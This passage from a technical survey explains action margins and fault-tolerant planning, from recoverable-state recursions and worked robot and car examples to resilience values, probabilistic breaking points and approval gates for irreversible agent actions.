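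If the policy that takes over can bring the system back into $R_n$, the full margin is restored and the system can withstand another n arbitrary actions. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) uses an allowance that resets in this way, though its controller may also correct errors between faults in the same group.

### Every action, or just one

A recoverable state needs only one action that is good whatever its outcome, while a state in $R_1$ needs all its actions to be good. Cell 2 is recoverable because the robot can stay there forever, but it is not in $R_1$ because the robot can also leave for cell 1.

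Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, draws the same distinction for systems that change continuously. A set is *viable* if at least one possible path from each of its states stays inside the set, and *invariant* if all possible paths do. The two properties coincide when each state has only one possible future. A planner has many possible futures, so staying inside a set that is viable but not invariant depends on the actions it chooses.

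Gao and colleagues also give a version of the recursion with "some successor" in place of "every successor". This version doesn't quite test for recoverability, because reaching a safe successor may depend on luck, as when a braking car happens to be on a dry road.

The same mistake is easy to make with backward reachable sets in the control literature. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) uses the term *minimal backward reachable set* for the states that cannot avoid a target whatever the control input. If the target is an obstacle, these are the unrecoverable states. The *maximal* set contains the states from which a controller can steer into the target despite the worst disturbances. States outside the maximal set are not necessarily safe from arbitrary actions, because a disturbance such as a gust of wind may help those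 actions reach the target. A safe action margin therefore has to allow for disturbances that push the system toward the obstacle.

### One search backwards

Computing the sets one by one means going through all the transitions in every round. A breadth-first search, which visits states in order of their distance from a starting set, gets all the margins in one go:

1. For each state, list the states that have a transition into it (its predecessors).
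2. Give every unrecoverable state the distance 0 and put them all in a queue.
3. Take the state at the front of the queue. Give each of its predecessors that has no distance yet a distance one greater, and put it at the back.
4. Repeat step 3 until the queue is empty.

The action margin of a recoverable state is its distance minus one. A state with no assigned distance has an infinite margin. Every possible outcome of an action counts as a transition, so the distance already accounts for unlucky outcomes.

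The search processes each transition once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions. The corridor has 21, three for each of its seven cells. A system with a million states, ten actions in each state and three possible results per action has 30 million, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. The difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for the safety value.

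*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) also ranks states outwards from those already lost, adding one for each disturbance. Its controller acts between disturbances, so the method has to alternate the ranking with a step that solves a game. Computing the action margin doesn't require solving a game, because nobody intervenes until the n arbitrary actions are over.

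### Counting to the last recoverable state

From cell x of the corridor, where x is at least 2, the robot stays out of the drop for x − 1 arbitrary actions. But its recovery is guaranteed only after at most x − 2 arbitrary actions, because one more could leave it in cell 1, from which it might not recover.

| Robot starts in | Arbitrary actions without falling | Arbitrary actions after which it can still recover |
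|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Cell 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cell 6 | 5 | 4 |

The action margin, given in the last column, is the number to use. Suppose an engineer starts the robot in cell 4, lets a faulty program run for three actions and then inspects the robot. It is undamaged, perhaps in cell 1, so the engineer concludes that it can tolerate three errors. But the robot then slides into the drop even though the proper controller has taken over.

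The larger number would be right if someone could lift the robot out of cell 1, but then the model should include lifting as an action. With that action included, cell 1 would be recoverable, the search would start from cell 0 alone, and the action margin itself would be x − 1.

In the corridor the mistake costs one action. In a fast vehicle, the unrecoverable region can be dozens of decisions deep.

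### A car approaching an obstacle

A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres away. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Its controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. How many wrong decisions can the controller make before the car has to brake?

If the worst error is to coast, each wrong decision uses 2 metres and leaves the speed unchanged. If the controller can also accelerate by mistake at 3 metres per second squared, the worst error uses slightly more road and also lengthens the stopping distance.

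| Wrong decisions so far | Coasting: metres left | Coasting: metres needed to stop | Accelerating: metres left | Accelerating: metres needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 43.0 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 43.7 |

With the same position, speed and brakes, the car has an action margin of 2 if it can only coast and 1 if it can accelerate. The margin depends on which actions are possible, including those that no sensible driver would choose. Limiting the acceleration to 1 metre per second squared raises the margin back to 2, with about 18 centimetres to spare after the second error.

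Counting actions until the collision instead would greatly overestimate how many arbitrary actions are safe. A coasting car stays clear of the obstacle for 22 decisions, but after the third it no longer has room to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a continuous version of this calculation at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, includes a rule for following another car. As Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets it out, the gap between the cars must be positive and exceed

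$$v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration, $b_r$ its comfortable braking rate and $b_f$ the front car's emergency braking rate. The response time ρ is the longest the rear car may take before it starts to brake, and its behaviour during that time is arbitrary. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ for the whole of ρ and the front car brakes at $b_f$. Hasuo shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, and the rule keeps it positive at both moments.

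The rule gives the same answers as the table. For a stationary obstacle, a ρ of one decision requires 43.2 metres and a ρ of two decisions requires 46.5, so a car 45 metres away has a margin of 1. Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 metres per second squared for acceleration, 4 for comfortable braking and 8 for emergency braking. With these values, two cars both travelling at 20 metres per second need a gap of about 34 metres. About 9 of those metres allow for the three arbitrary decisions that fit into 0.3 seconds.

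As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) summarises the model, a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake in any way its limits permit. It has to carry out a prescribed manoeuvre only when the distance is no longer safe.

The guarantee holds whatever the car itself does during ρ, but only if other drivers' behaviour is restricted. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that no action is absolutely safe, because a car with other cars on all sides cannot stop them driving into it. In the nested sets, "every possible next state" includes the results of other drivers' actions. If those drivers may do anything, $R_0$ is practically empty on a busy road, so there is nothing to build the other sets from.

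### When outcomes have probabilities

The nested sets treat a one-in-a-million outcome like a certain one. If the designer knows the probabilities, a recursion gives the highest chance of reaching an unrecoverable state that any n actions can produce. Let $U$ be the set of unrecoverable states and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Set $p_k(s) = 1$ for every state in $U$ and every k. For all other states, start with $p_0(s) = 0$ and compute

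$$p_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; p_k(s')$$

Each round of the recursion adds one more action by the stranger, and the maximum corresponds to a stranger who sees the results of earlier actions and always picks the most dangerous next one. Because states in $U$ keep the value 1, $p_n(s)$ is the chance of entering $U$ at any point during the n actions. This chance is zero exactly when $s$ is in $R_n$, so the original guarantee is the special case $p_n(s) = 0$. The recursion takes n passes over the transitions, while the breadth-first search takes one.

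Suppose the corridor floor is wet, and a robot that moves left skids one cell further than intended one time in a hundred. Cells 4 and 5 now have the same action margin, 1, because two moves to the left from either cell can end in cell 1 or beyond. Those two moves, the worst the robot can make, lead to an unrecoverable state with probability 0.0199 (about 2%) from cell 4, but only 0.0001 from cell 5, where the robot has to skid both times.

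Mathematicians who study random processes also consider the worst case over controls. *Viability, Invariance and Reachability for Controlled Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2010), motivated by gene networks, defines a set as invariant if the process stays inside it with probability one under every control. The test finds the largest average distance from the set that any control can produce, giving later moments less weight. The set is invariant if this value is zero from every starting point in the set.

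The recursion is no longer useful when no policy can reduce the chance of failure to zero, because every state is then unrecoverable under the strict definition and $p_n$ is 1 everywhere. The designer has to relax the definition so that $U$ contains only the states from which even the best policy fails with more than some probability, chosen by judging how much risk is acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) similarly classifies actions as safe or irrecoverable relative to a chosen probability $p$. It assumes that an irrecoverable action leads to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps with at least some minimum probability.

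### When a single action is enough

The car example ignored steering. On a two-lane road with traffic, a driver can swerve into an oncoming lorry at almost any moment, so nearly every moving car has an action margin of 0. Similarly, a software agent with command-line access can delete a database in almost any state. If every state has an action that may do irreversible harm, $R_1$ is empty and the action margin is 0 wherever it is defined.

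This is the main objection to action margins, and it is mathematically correct. A designer does learn from a zero margin that there is no buffer and that safety depends entirely on the planner never choosing the fatal action. But a planner can't use a margin that is the same everywhere to choose between routes. Averaging over random actions, as in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), makes zeros rarer because a random choice is seldom the fatal one, but it gives up the guarantee. Three other replies still account for the worst case, though each has a drawback.

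**Removing or gating the action.** If the robot's designer disables "left" in cell 2, no sequence of actions leads from any of cells 2 to 6 into the drop, so the margin of all five cells goes from small to infinite. Something the planner cannot override has to block the action. A policy that avoids it isn't enough, because the margin exists to cover the policy's mistakes.

If a system occasionally needs the action, a gate can block it until certain conditions are met. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that, however poor the planner, such a gate lets an irreversible action start only if its listed preconditions are true at that moment, and a restricted action only after the robot has received permission from the ground. The proof assumes that the sensors are accurate, that actions change only what their descriptions list, and that nothing else changes between the last check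 and the start. Even then, the gate checks only the listed preconditions, so a robot could meet all of them and still drill into the wrong rock.

An approval gate causes delay, takes human attention and requires someone to decide which actions it should cover. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, measured some of these effects for AI agents. They sorted 536 software tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone, and applied a guard based on these classes to 2,158 recorded runs. The guard stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 runs with an attack that they could trace to an action, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added only nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs. However, 29 attacks is a small sample, and attackers in recorded runs can't adapt to the guard. The classification also seems less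 settled, because for 118 of 481 comparable tools, the tools' own annotations implied a different class from the one in Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry.

Removing an action can also reduce safety, because the system may have needed that action to avoid a hazard. If a bus company forbids braking harder than 4 metres per second squared to protect standing passengers, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second grows from 40 to 50 metres. A bus travelling at that speed 45 metres from an obstacle had a small margin before the change, but is now in an unrecoverable state. The planner therefore has to recompute the unrecoverable set after every change to the list of actions, before it computes any margins.

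**Weighting actions by likelihood.** The plain count treats a slight drift and a full swerve into traffic as one error each. A designer can instead give more weight to less likely errors. A natural weight is $-\log_{10}$ of an error's probability, so that a one-in-a-thousand error has weight 3 and a one-in-a-million error has weight 6. The margin is then the smallest total weight of any route to an unrecoverable state. If errors are independent, that total gives the probability of the most likely fatal sequence. Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the lowest-weight route found so far, replaces the breadth-first search and takes only slightly longer.

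In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) count the decisions that a disturbance has to override before a policy fails. They note that weighting the disturbances would change the measure from "how many disturbances" to "total disturbance cost", but leave this for future work, partly because setting precise costs requires detailed knowledge of the domain.

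Costs can also represent the damage an action does. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a danger counter to a standard planning language. A dangerous action raises the counter by a set amount if its danger condition holds, and a plan is safe if the counter ends at or below a threshold. The paper's tests set the threshold to zero, so one triggered danger makes a plan unsafe. A higher threshold would allow some minor dangers, and actions such as cleaning up a spill could lower the counter. But this definition of safety depends only on the counter's final value, so a plan that leaves a spill on the floor for an hour before mopping it up could count as safe even if somebody slipped in the meantime.

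A sum has a further weakness, because a generous allowance for small losses may be large enough to permit one irreparable loss. *POLAR* (2026), a method for AI agents that call software tools, therefore uses a veto as well as a sum. An action with an exact inverse gets full weight for reversibility, one that the agent can only compensate for gets a reduced weight, and one that permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system gets zero. After a sequence of actions, the method searches for a way back and reports both a cumulative loss and a hard gate.

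**Making actions reversible.** If a database has only one copy, an agent that can delete it has a margin of 0. If there are three copies and each takes a separate command to delete, the agent needs three wrong actions to lose the data, so the margin is 2. If a single command can erase all three, the margin is 0 again, so the margin depends on whether the agent can reach the backups.

*Parallax* (2026) automates the copying. Before an agent overwrites a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database, the system takes a snapshot that it can restore later. Snapshots take storage and time, and they can't undo effects outside the system, such as an email that someone has already read. *Parallax* gates actions with such effects behind human approval. Even inside the system, a snapshot may not be enough. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery with files, databases, browsers and the version-control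 program Git, and found that success depended on what state had been captured, what had changed since and which recovery route they used.

Better planning can't remove these costs, according to *Revisable by Design* (2026). The paper puts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those it can't even compensate for. The costs of the last two classes come from how the tools are designed, so only changing the tools can reduce them, for example by adding a way to cancel an order or moving the irreversible step to the end of the workflow. Even if 95% of a task's actions are reversible, a run of 200 actions can be expected to include ten that aren't.

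Designers might instead reward the agent for keeping things reversible, but an article from the Future of Life Institute describes two problems with this. An agent that has to keep its starting state reachable has a reason to prevent every irreversible event around it, including people eating their food. And if the task requires an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the agent gets no further penalty for any damage it does afterward. The action margin has the second problem too. It is 0 in every unrecoverable state, so once the system is in one, the margin can't be used to choose the least harmful of the remaining actions.

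## Plans that tolerate a limited number of faults

The action margin assumes that no correction happens until the arbitrary actions are over. When faults are scattered, the planner acts correctly between them. This is not necessarily safer, because the correct actions also move the system and can take it to a state where a single fault is fatal.

### A path past a drop

A robot travels along a one-way path from A through B to C. It can't stop until it reaches C, where it stays. At each place it can drive straight on or veer to the side. A railing protects A, so a robot that veers there still ends up at B. At B there is a drop beside the path and no railing.

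| Robot is in | Straight on leads to | Veering leads to | Action margin | Faults tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | 1 | 0 |
| B | C | the drop | 0 | 0 |
| C | C | C | infinite | any number |

It takes two arbitrary actions in a row for the robot to fall from A, so A has an action margin of 1. This margin only guarantees that the robot will not fall if its next action is faulty. Every plan from A passes through B, where a single fault sends the robot over the edge, so the robot loses its margin even if it drives to B correctly.

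The action margin can therefore overstate how many faults a plan tolerates, but it can't understate the number if faults can produce any available action and can occur in a row. A state with an action margin of n has some sequence of n + 1 actions that may end in an unrecoverable state, and n + 1 consecutive faults could produce that sequence. In the corridor the two numbers are equal, because the robot can stay where it is between faults. If there were always a correct action between faults, a robot that keeps moving right would tolerate any number of faults from cell 3, even though the action margin there is 1.

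The number of faults a robot can tolerate also depends on what it is required to do. Suppose the robot on the path could wait at A. If it only has to avoid the drop, it can wait there forever. A fault might push it to B, but it would then drive straight to C, so it would take a second fault to make it fall. If it has to reach C, it must pass B, where a single fault can still make it fall.

For requirements that only forbid hazardous states, the nested sets of the action margin need one change. Let $F_0$ be the set of recoverable states, $\mathrm{next}(s,a)$ the possible results of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathrm{fault}(s)$ the states to which a fault in $s$ can lead. Then $F_k$ is the largest set of states inside $F_{k-1}$ for which

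$$\text{every } s \in F_k \text{ has an action } a \text{ with } \mathrm{next}(s,a) \subseteq F_k \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{fault}(s) \subseteq F_{k-1}$$

A fault may move the system down one level, but a correct action must keep it on its current level. On the path without waiting, $F_0$ contains A, B and C. $F_1$ excludes B because a fault there leads to the drop, and A because both its actions lead to B. The corresponding set for arbitrary actions, $R_1$, still contains A.

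### Counting faults inside the planning problem

A plan is *n-fault-tolerant* if it meets its requirement in every run with at most n faults. A planner that can handle an opponent can find such plans, provided that the state includes the number of faults that may still happen. Grover and colleagues give a general construction. In the corridor, with at most two faults, it works like this:

1. Make three copies of each cell, labelled with the number of faults left: 2, 1 or 0.
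2. When the robot chooses an action in a copy labelled 2 or 1, let an imagined opponent either allow the action or replace it with a fault.
3. After a fault, continue in a copy with a label one lower. In copies labelled 0, the robot's actions always go through.

A policy that stays safe whatever the opponent does is 2-fault-tolerant. The seven cells become 21 states, one for each cell and label, and the opponent decides in 42 further states, one for each cell, action and non-zero label. The problem therefore grows in proportion to the number of faults allowed. The policy may also depend on the label, so a robot might take a shortcut along an edge only after both allowed faults have occurred. This is sensible only if two is a true upper limit, because a third fault could still happen in reality.

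Planners usually work from a compact description of the problem, in which 20 on/off variables describe about a million states. A counter from 0 to 3 adds only two variables but quadruples the number of states. The opponent often adds more difficulty than the counter, because it makes the results of actions uncertain. Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior*, note that planning with such actions is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the description, but that good solvers exist.

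A fault counter treats each fault as a one-off. But a fault may also be evidence that the planner's model is wrong, in which case the planner should expect more of them. Ciolek and colleagues therefore let the designer supply several models, from optimistic to pessimistic, each with its own goal. Their robot can walk or run along a corridor:

- In the most optimistic model, every movement succeeds, and the robot has to arrive without a scratch.
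- In the middle model, movements succeed but may scratch the robot, so it only has to arrive.
- In the most pessimistic model, walking may fail and running may break the robot, so it has to return to its base for servicing.

The robot starts with the optimistic model and moves to a more pessimistic one when it observes something that the current model rules out. A solution has to leave the robot able to meet the goal of whichever model it ends up with. The robot therefore cannot run, even at the start, because a broken robot could not reach any of the goals. Ciolek and colleagues translate all the models and the switches between them into a single planning problem. Their method specifies what the system should aim for once faults have put the original goal out of reach, but it does not count faults.

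### Computing how many faults each state tolerates

The copying method requires the designer to choose the number of faults in advance. A line of research on games instead computes how many faults the system can tolerate from each state. It began with *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016). In these games, a fault can override the system's move, and the designer lists where faults may lead but assumes nothing about how often they happen. The 2016 algorithm covers requirements that only forbid certain states. Neider and colleagues extended the approach to requirements that also demand progress, such as answering every request. These are harder to handle because a system that waits in a safe state may not be making the required progress.

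The *resilience value* of a state is the smallest number of faults that can make even the best policy fail from there. It is the breaking point of the most tolerant policy, so a state with value 3 tolerates two faults. The algorithm starts by giving the value 0 to every state from which the system may fail without any faults, even with the best policy. It then alternates between two updates:

- **Disturbance update.** If a fault in a state can lead to a state with value k, the state gets the value k + 1. If several such values are possible, it gets the lowest.
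- **Risk update.** If the system cannot meet its requirement from a state without risking a visit to a state of value k or lower, the state gets the value k, again the lowest that applies.

On the one-way path, the drop starts with the value 0. The disturbance update gives B the value 1, because a fault there leads to the drop. The risk update gives A the value 1, because both actions at A lead to B. C never gets a value, because no fault there does harm.

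The risk update accounts for the requirement. If the robot can wait at A and only has to avoid the drop, it can stay away from B, so the risk update leaves A without a value. The next disturbance update gives A the value 2, because a fault can push the robot from A to B. If the robot has to reach C, waiting forever counts as failure, so the risk update gives A the value 1.

States that never get a number tolerate any finite number of faults. Neider and colleagues divide them into two kinds, with values ω and ω + 1. From a state with value ω, the system meets its requirement if the faults eventually stop, but may fail if they go on forever. From a state with value ω + 1, it succeeds even if they never stop. For example, a fault might be able to push a robot out of its depot but never into danger. If the robot has to visit the depot repeatedly, it can return after each push, so endless faults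 do no harm. If it has to eventually stay in the depot for good, endless faults can prevent that. Solving one extra game, in which an opponent may cause a fault at every step, finds all the ω + 1 states, because they are the states from which the system still wins.

The finite values are always smaller than the number of states, so the updates settle after a number of rounds proportional to the number of states. Each risk update requires solving ordinary games without faults, and in total the algorithm solves a number of these games proportional to the number of states, plus the extra game for ω + 1. This adds only a polynomial factor to the time needed to solve the original problem. For parity games, a standard form into which a planner can translate most requirements about progress, the total time is quasipolynomial, which is slightly worse than polynomial. Neider and colleagues point out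 that the earlier method of Huang and colleagues works for one fixed number of faults, so a designer who wants the largest possible number has to run it repeatedly.

The algorithm is correct only for requirements whose outcome doesn't depend on any finite opening stretch of the run. Requirements that involve wear and tear violate this condition. Suppose a robot's casing survives two falls but not a third, and the robot falls only because of faults. Without faults it never fails, so no state starts with the value 0, and the algorithm wrongly classifies the robot as tolerating any number of faults. The designer can fix this by including the number of falls in the state.

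Two policies can have the same resilience value even when one is preferable. In an example from Neider and colleagues, a first fault defeats both of a system's options, but one of them leads to a state from which a lucky second fault could rescue the system. The value also ignores how well a policy does its job, so the most tolerant plan may be slower or produce worse results than a more fragile one.

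### Occasional spikes in continuous systems

The game methods assume that someone has listed where each fault leads. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) shows how to generate this list automatically for a machine that moves continuously. Its example is a robot that serves coffee in an office and sometimes drives through spilled water. No controller can guarantee that the coffee arrives if the designer assumes water everywhere and all the time, but the robot may slip into a door frame if the designer ignores the water.

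They give the disturbance two limits, a narrow one that normally holds and a wide one for occasional spikes. They divide the state space into a grid and compute the possible transitions between cells under each limit. Transitions possible only under the wide limit count as faults, and a version of the two updates then assigns resilience values to the cells. Because a slipping robot ends up near where it was heading, the result of a fault depends on the chosen action as well as the state. The disturbance update therefore gives a cell a value only when none of its remaining actions avoids the risk.

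In one test, a simple wheeled robot had to reach a target through either a narrow passage or a wide one. Both passages were safe under the normal disturbance of at most 0.05 in each direction, so the standard tool, SCOTS, routed the robot through the narrow one, which was shorter. The new tool routed it through the wide passage, both for disturbance spikes of up to 0.5 and for those of up to 2. The states had 16 different resilience values with the smaller spikes but only three with the larger ones, because fewer of the larger spikes were enough to push the robot into an obstacle.

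The standard tool took 24 minutes on this problem, while the new one took 49 minutes for the large spikes and more than seven hours for the small ones. The extra rounds for the additional resilience values presumably explain much of that difference. A harder problem with two targets and several obstacles took 17 hours. Parallel processing, which was not used, could shorten these times, but they are long for a robot with a three-dimensional state. In return, the controller is guaranteed to tolerate at least as many spikes on the real system as the grid indicates, and a finer grid might yield a more tolerant one.

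The tests also included a choice between the two kinds of infinite tolerance. In an open space, the robot could either visit the right-hand target repeatedly or settle permanently in the left-hand one. When the left-hand target was large enough to keep the robot inside despite the spikes, the robot went to whichever target was closer. When Samuel and colleagues shrank the left-hand target, endless spikes could prevent the robot from settling there but could not prevent it from repeatedly visiting the right-hand one, so it went right from every starting point. With obstacles present, a run of consecutive spikes could push the robot into a wall from anywhere, so every state had a finite value.

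### Breaking points when outcomes are uncertain

In a system with chance, even a policy that suffers no faults may sometimes fail. A designer then has to require a minimum probability of success, such as reaching the goal with probability above 0.9. Faults break the policy if they push the probability down to that threshold or below. Grover and colleagues count them in two ways. Let $D$ be the number of faults in a run, and let δ range over all the ways of timing faults that break the policy:

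$$\text{expected breaking point} = \inf_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[D], \qquad \text{worst-case breaking point} = \inf_{\delta}\, \min\{k : P_{\delta}(D \le k) = 1\}$$

The expected breaking point is the lowest average number of faults per run that lets an adversary break the policy. The worst-case breaking point is the smallest limit on faults in any single run that still lets an adversary break it. Suppose the robot on the one-way path has to reach C with probability above 0.9. An adversary needs to cause a fault at B in only one run out of ten, so the expected breaking point is 0.1 and the worst-case breaking point is 1.

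Grover and colleagues give an example in which the policy has to reach its goal with probability above 0.4. One fault per run isn't enough to break the policy, but two are, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. The expected breaking point is only 1.1, because the adversary always causes a fault in the first state but causes a second in only 20% of the runs that reach a later state. If half the runs reach that state, the average is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 faults per run.

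The average suits systems with frequent faults, but it can hide rare situations in which very few faults are enough to cause failure. Grover and colleagues therefore consider the worst case more informative for robustness guarantees.

Chance also removes the upper limit on finite breaking points. Suppose that a fault at B sends the robot over the edge half the time and otherwise leaves it at B. If the robot must avoid the drop with probability above 0.001, the adversary needs up to ten faults in a run, although the path has only four states including the drop. If the required probability is only above zero, the adversary has to keep causing faults until the robot falls. This takes two faults on average, but no fixed number is always enough, so the worst-case breaking point is infinite.

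Some policies fail only if faults continue forever. For these, Grover and colleagues measure the *frequency* of faults, which is the long-run share of steps with a fault. In the corridor with a locked gate between cells 3 and 4, a robot starts in cell 4, has to reach cell 6, and always tries to move right. A fault makes it move left. No finite number of faults can stop the robot, because it arrives soon after the last one. But if a fault sends it back to cell 4 each time it reaches cell 5, it never arrives. This requires a fault in every second step, so the frequency breaking point is 0.5.

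A requirement that only forbids hazardous states doesn't need this measure, because entering a hazardous state violates the requirement permanently, without any further faults.

**Computing the breaking point.** For a given policy π, let $V_i(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching a hazardous state from $s$ with at most $i$ faults. It is 1 in hazardous states. Elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

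$$V_i(s) = \max\Bigl\{ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V_i(s'),\;\; \max_{d} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, d)\, V_{i-1}(s') \Bigr\}$$

where $d$ ranges over the possible faults, and the second term is absent for $i = 0$. The first term stands for a correct step, which leaves the allowance of faults unchanged, and the second for a fault, which reduces it by one. The planner computes $V_0$, then $V_1$, and so on. If the policy has to stay safe with probability above $p$, the worst-case breaking point is the first $i$ for which $V_i$ in the starting state is at least $1 - p$.

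The table gives the difficulty of each calculation. The time needed to solve a problem in P grows polynomially with the size of the model. For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but may need much longer to find one. A problem in PSPACE needs only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time.

| What to compute | For a given policy | For the most tolerant policy |
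|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faults | P | as hard as a stochastic shortest-path game |
| Expected frequency of faults | P | as hard as a stochastic shortest-path game |
| Worst-case number of faults | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Worst-case frequency of faults | P | NP |

In a stochastic shortest-path game, two players and chance determine the cost of reaching a target. Current algorithms for these games approach the exact answer only in the limit, so a planner has to accept an approximation. For a given policy, the time is polynomial in the size of the model and the number of faults, so the PSPACE entry is a problem only if the number of faults is enormous.

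For the worst-case number, the most tolerant policy may have to depend on how many faults have already happened. Grover and colleagues prove these results but report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the algorithms perform on large models. They also assume the planner has an explicit model and knows which state it is in, and they leave partly hidden states to future work.

### The trembling hand

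If designers know how often faults happen, they can replace the fault count with a probability. In game theory, a player with a *trembling hand* intends one move but occasionally makes another. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to planning. For every state and intended action, its model gives the probability of each action the agent may take by mistake. An agent might carry out the intended action with probability 0.9 and two others with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. The planner then looks for the policy most likely to reach the goal despite these errors.

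They assume that the agent may choose the wrong action, but that the environment carries out whatever action it chooses. This assumption suits faulty deliberation better than physical failures such as a slipping wheel. In their example, a robot assembling an arch may pick up the wrong block or put a block in the wrong place, while doing nothing carries no risk. If each action has a single known result, these errors make the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model for planning with known probabilities. If the environment can also respond unpredictably, the planner assumes the least favourable response and maximizes the probability of success.

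Samuel and colleagues see two drawbacks in using probabilities. Designers often struggle to obtain a model of how likely the disturbances are. They also can't determine from the best achievable probability of success whether the system would be certain to succeed if no large disturbance happened. A plan with a 0.98 probability of success might always succeed without large disturbances, or it might fail 2% of the time even without them.

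A probability and a count can also recommend different plans. Suppose a robot can take a short route with one dangerous step, at which a single fault is fatal, or a detour of 100 steps, on which only two faults in a row are fatal. Their breaking points are 1 and 2, so the count always favours the detour. The chance of disaster depends on how often faults happen and whether they cluster:

| Share of steps with a fault | Short route | Detour, independent faults | Detour, if half of all faults lead straight to another |
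|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1% | 22% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 21% | 73% |

With independent faults, the detour is ten times safer at the lowest fault rate and four times more dangerous at the highest. Clustered faults make the detour the worse choice at every rate in the table, even though the share of faulty steps is the same.

### Choosing a description for faulty deliberation

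A probability is the right way to describe a planner's errors if someone has measured its error rate in situations like those it will face, and if one error doesn't make the next more likely. In the model of Yu and colleagues, the chance of an error depends only on the current state and the intended action. That is plausible for physical slips, such as those of a nervous hand. Errors in deliberation are often more persistent, because a planner that has misunderstood its instructions will probably still misunderstand them at the next step. Asking it to think again may not help if the same flawed model produces the same answer. A designer can include the misunderstanding in the state, but then needs to know how often it arises and how long it lasts.

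Planning for a fixed number of faults doesn't require knowing how probable they are. It suits short tasks with rare faults of unknown cause, and its guarantee holds even if the faults are correlated, as long as their number stays within the limit. The chance of staying within the limit still depends on the fault rate and the length of the task. If a planner errs independently once in 10,000 actions on average, its chance of getting through 10,000 actions is 37% if it can tolerate no faults, 74% with one, 92% with two and 98% with three. Over 100,000 actions, however, the chance of at most three faults is only about 1%.

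For long tasks, a fixed number of faults is a poor description unless the system regains its full tolerance between faults. A fault frequency fits better when the work has no natural end and the question is whether the system makes progress faster than faults undo it. But a short burst of faults can destroy some systems even when the average frequency is low, so those systems also need a limit on how many faults can occur close together.

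The expected breaking point lets a designer use an average number of faults without assuming that the faults are independent. If the average per run stays below this point, no timing of the faults can break the policy, even if they cluster or occur in the worst places. On the one-way path, an average of fewer than 0.1 faults per run guarantees that the robot reaches C with probability above 0.9. Because the guarantee must cover the worst possible timing, the permitted average may be far lower than it would be for independent faults.

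If a misunderstanding lasts until someone intervenes, no correct actions separate the faults, and the action margin is again the number that matters.

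## Estimating a margin from random actions and past failures

The calculations so far need a list of states and the transitions between them. Nobody has such a list for a video game that an agent plays from screen images, or for a software agent working in a large code base. But designers can often run the system in simulation, stop it at any moment and see what happens next. If they can't, they may have a record of past failures. They can use either to estimate the margin, but not to guarantee it.

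### Random errors in the corridor

Suppose a fault makes the robot in cell 3 choose left, stay and right with equal probability. It needs at least two actions to reach cell 1, and the chance that the first two are both left is 1/9, or about 11%. With three actions, it can also get there by going left, staying and going left again, or by staying and then going left twice. Each of these sequences has a chance of 1/27, so the total chance of reaching cell 1 within three actions is 1/9 + 2/27 = 5/27, or about 19%.

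To turn these chances into a margin, the designer has to set a tolerance, the largest acceptable chance of reaching an unrecoverable state. From cell 3, the margin is one action at a tolerance of 5% and two at 15%, while the worst-case action margin is one.

The two kinds of margin can differ much more when there are many actions to choose from. If a software agent has 1,000 commands and one of them deletes the only copy of a database, its worst-case margin is 0. If it picks commands at random, it can issue 51 before the chance of deletion exceeds 5%.

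### True criticality

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured random errors by the reward they cost. Their *true criticality* is the expected loss of reward when n consecutive actions, starting at time t, are random:

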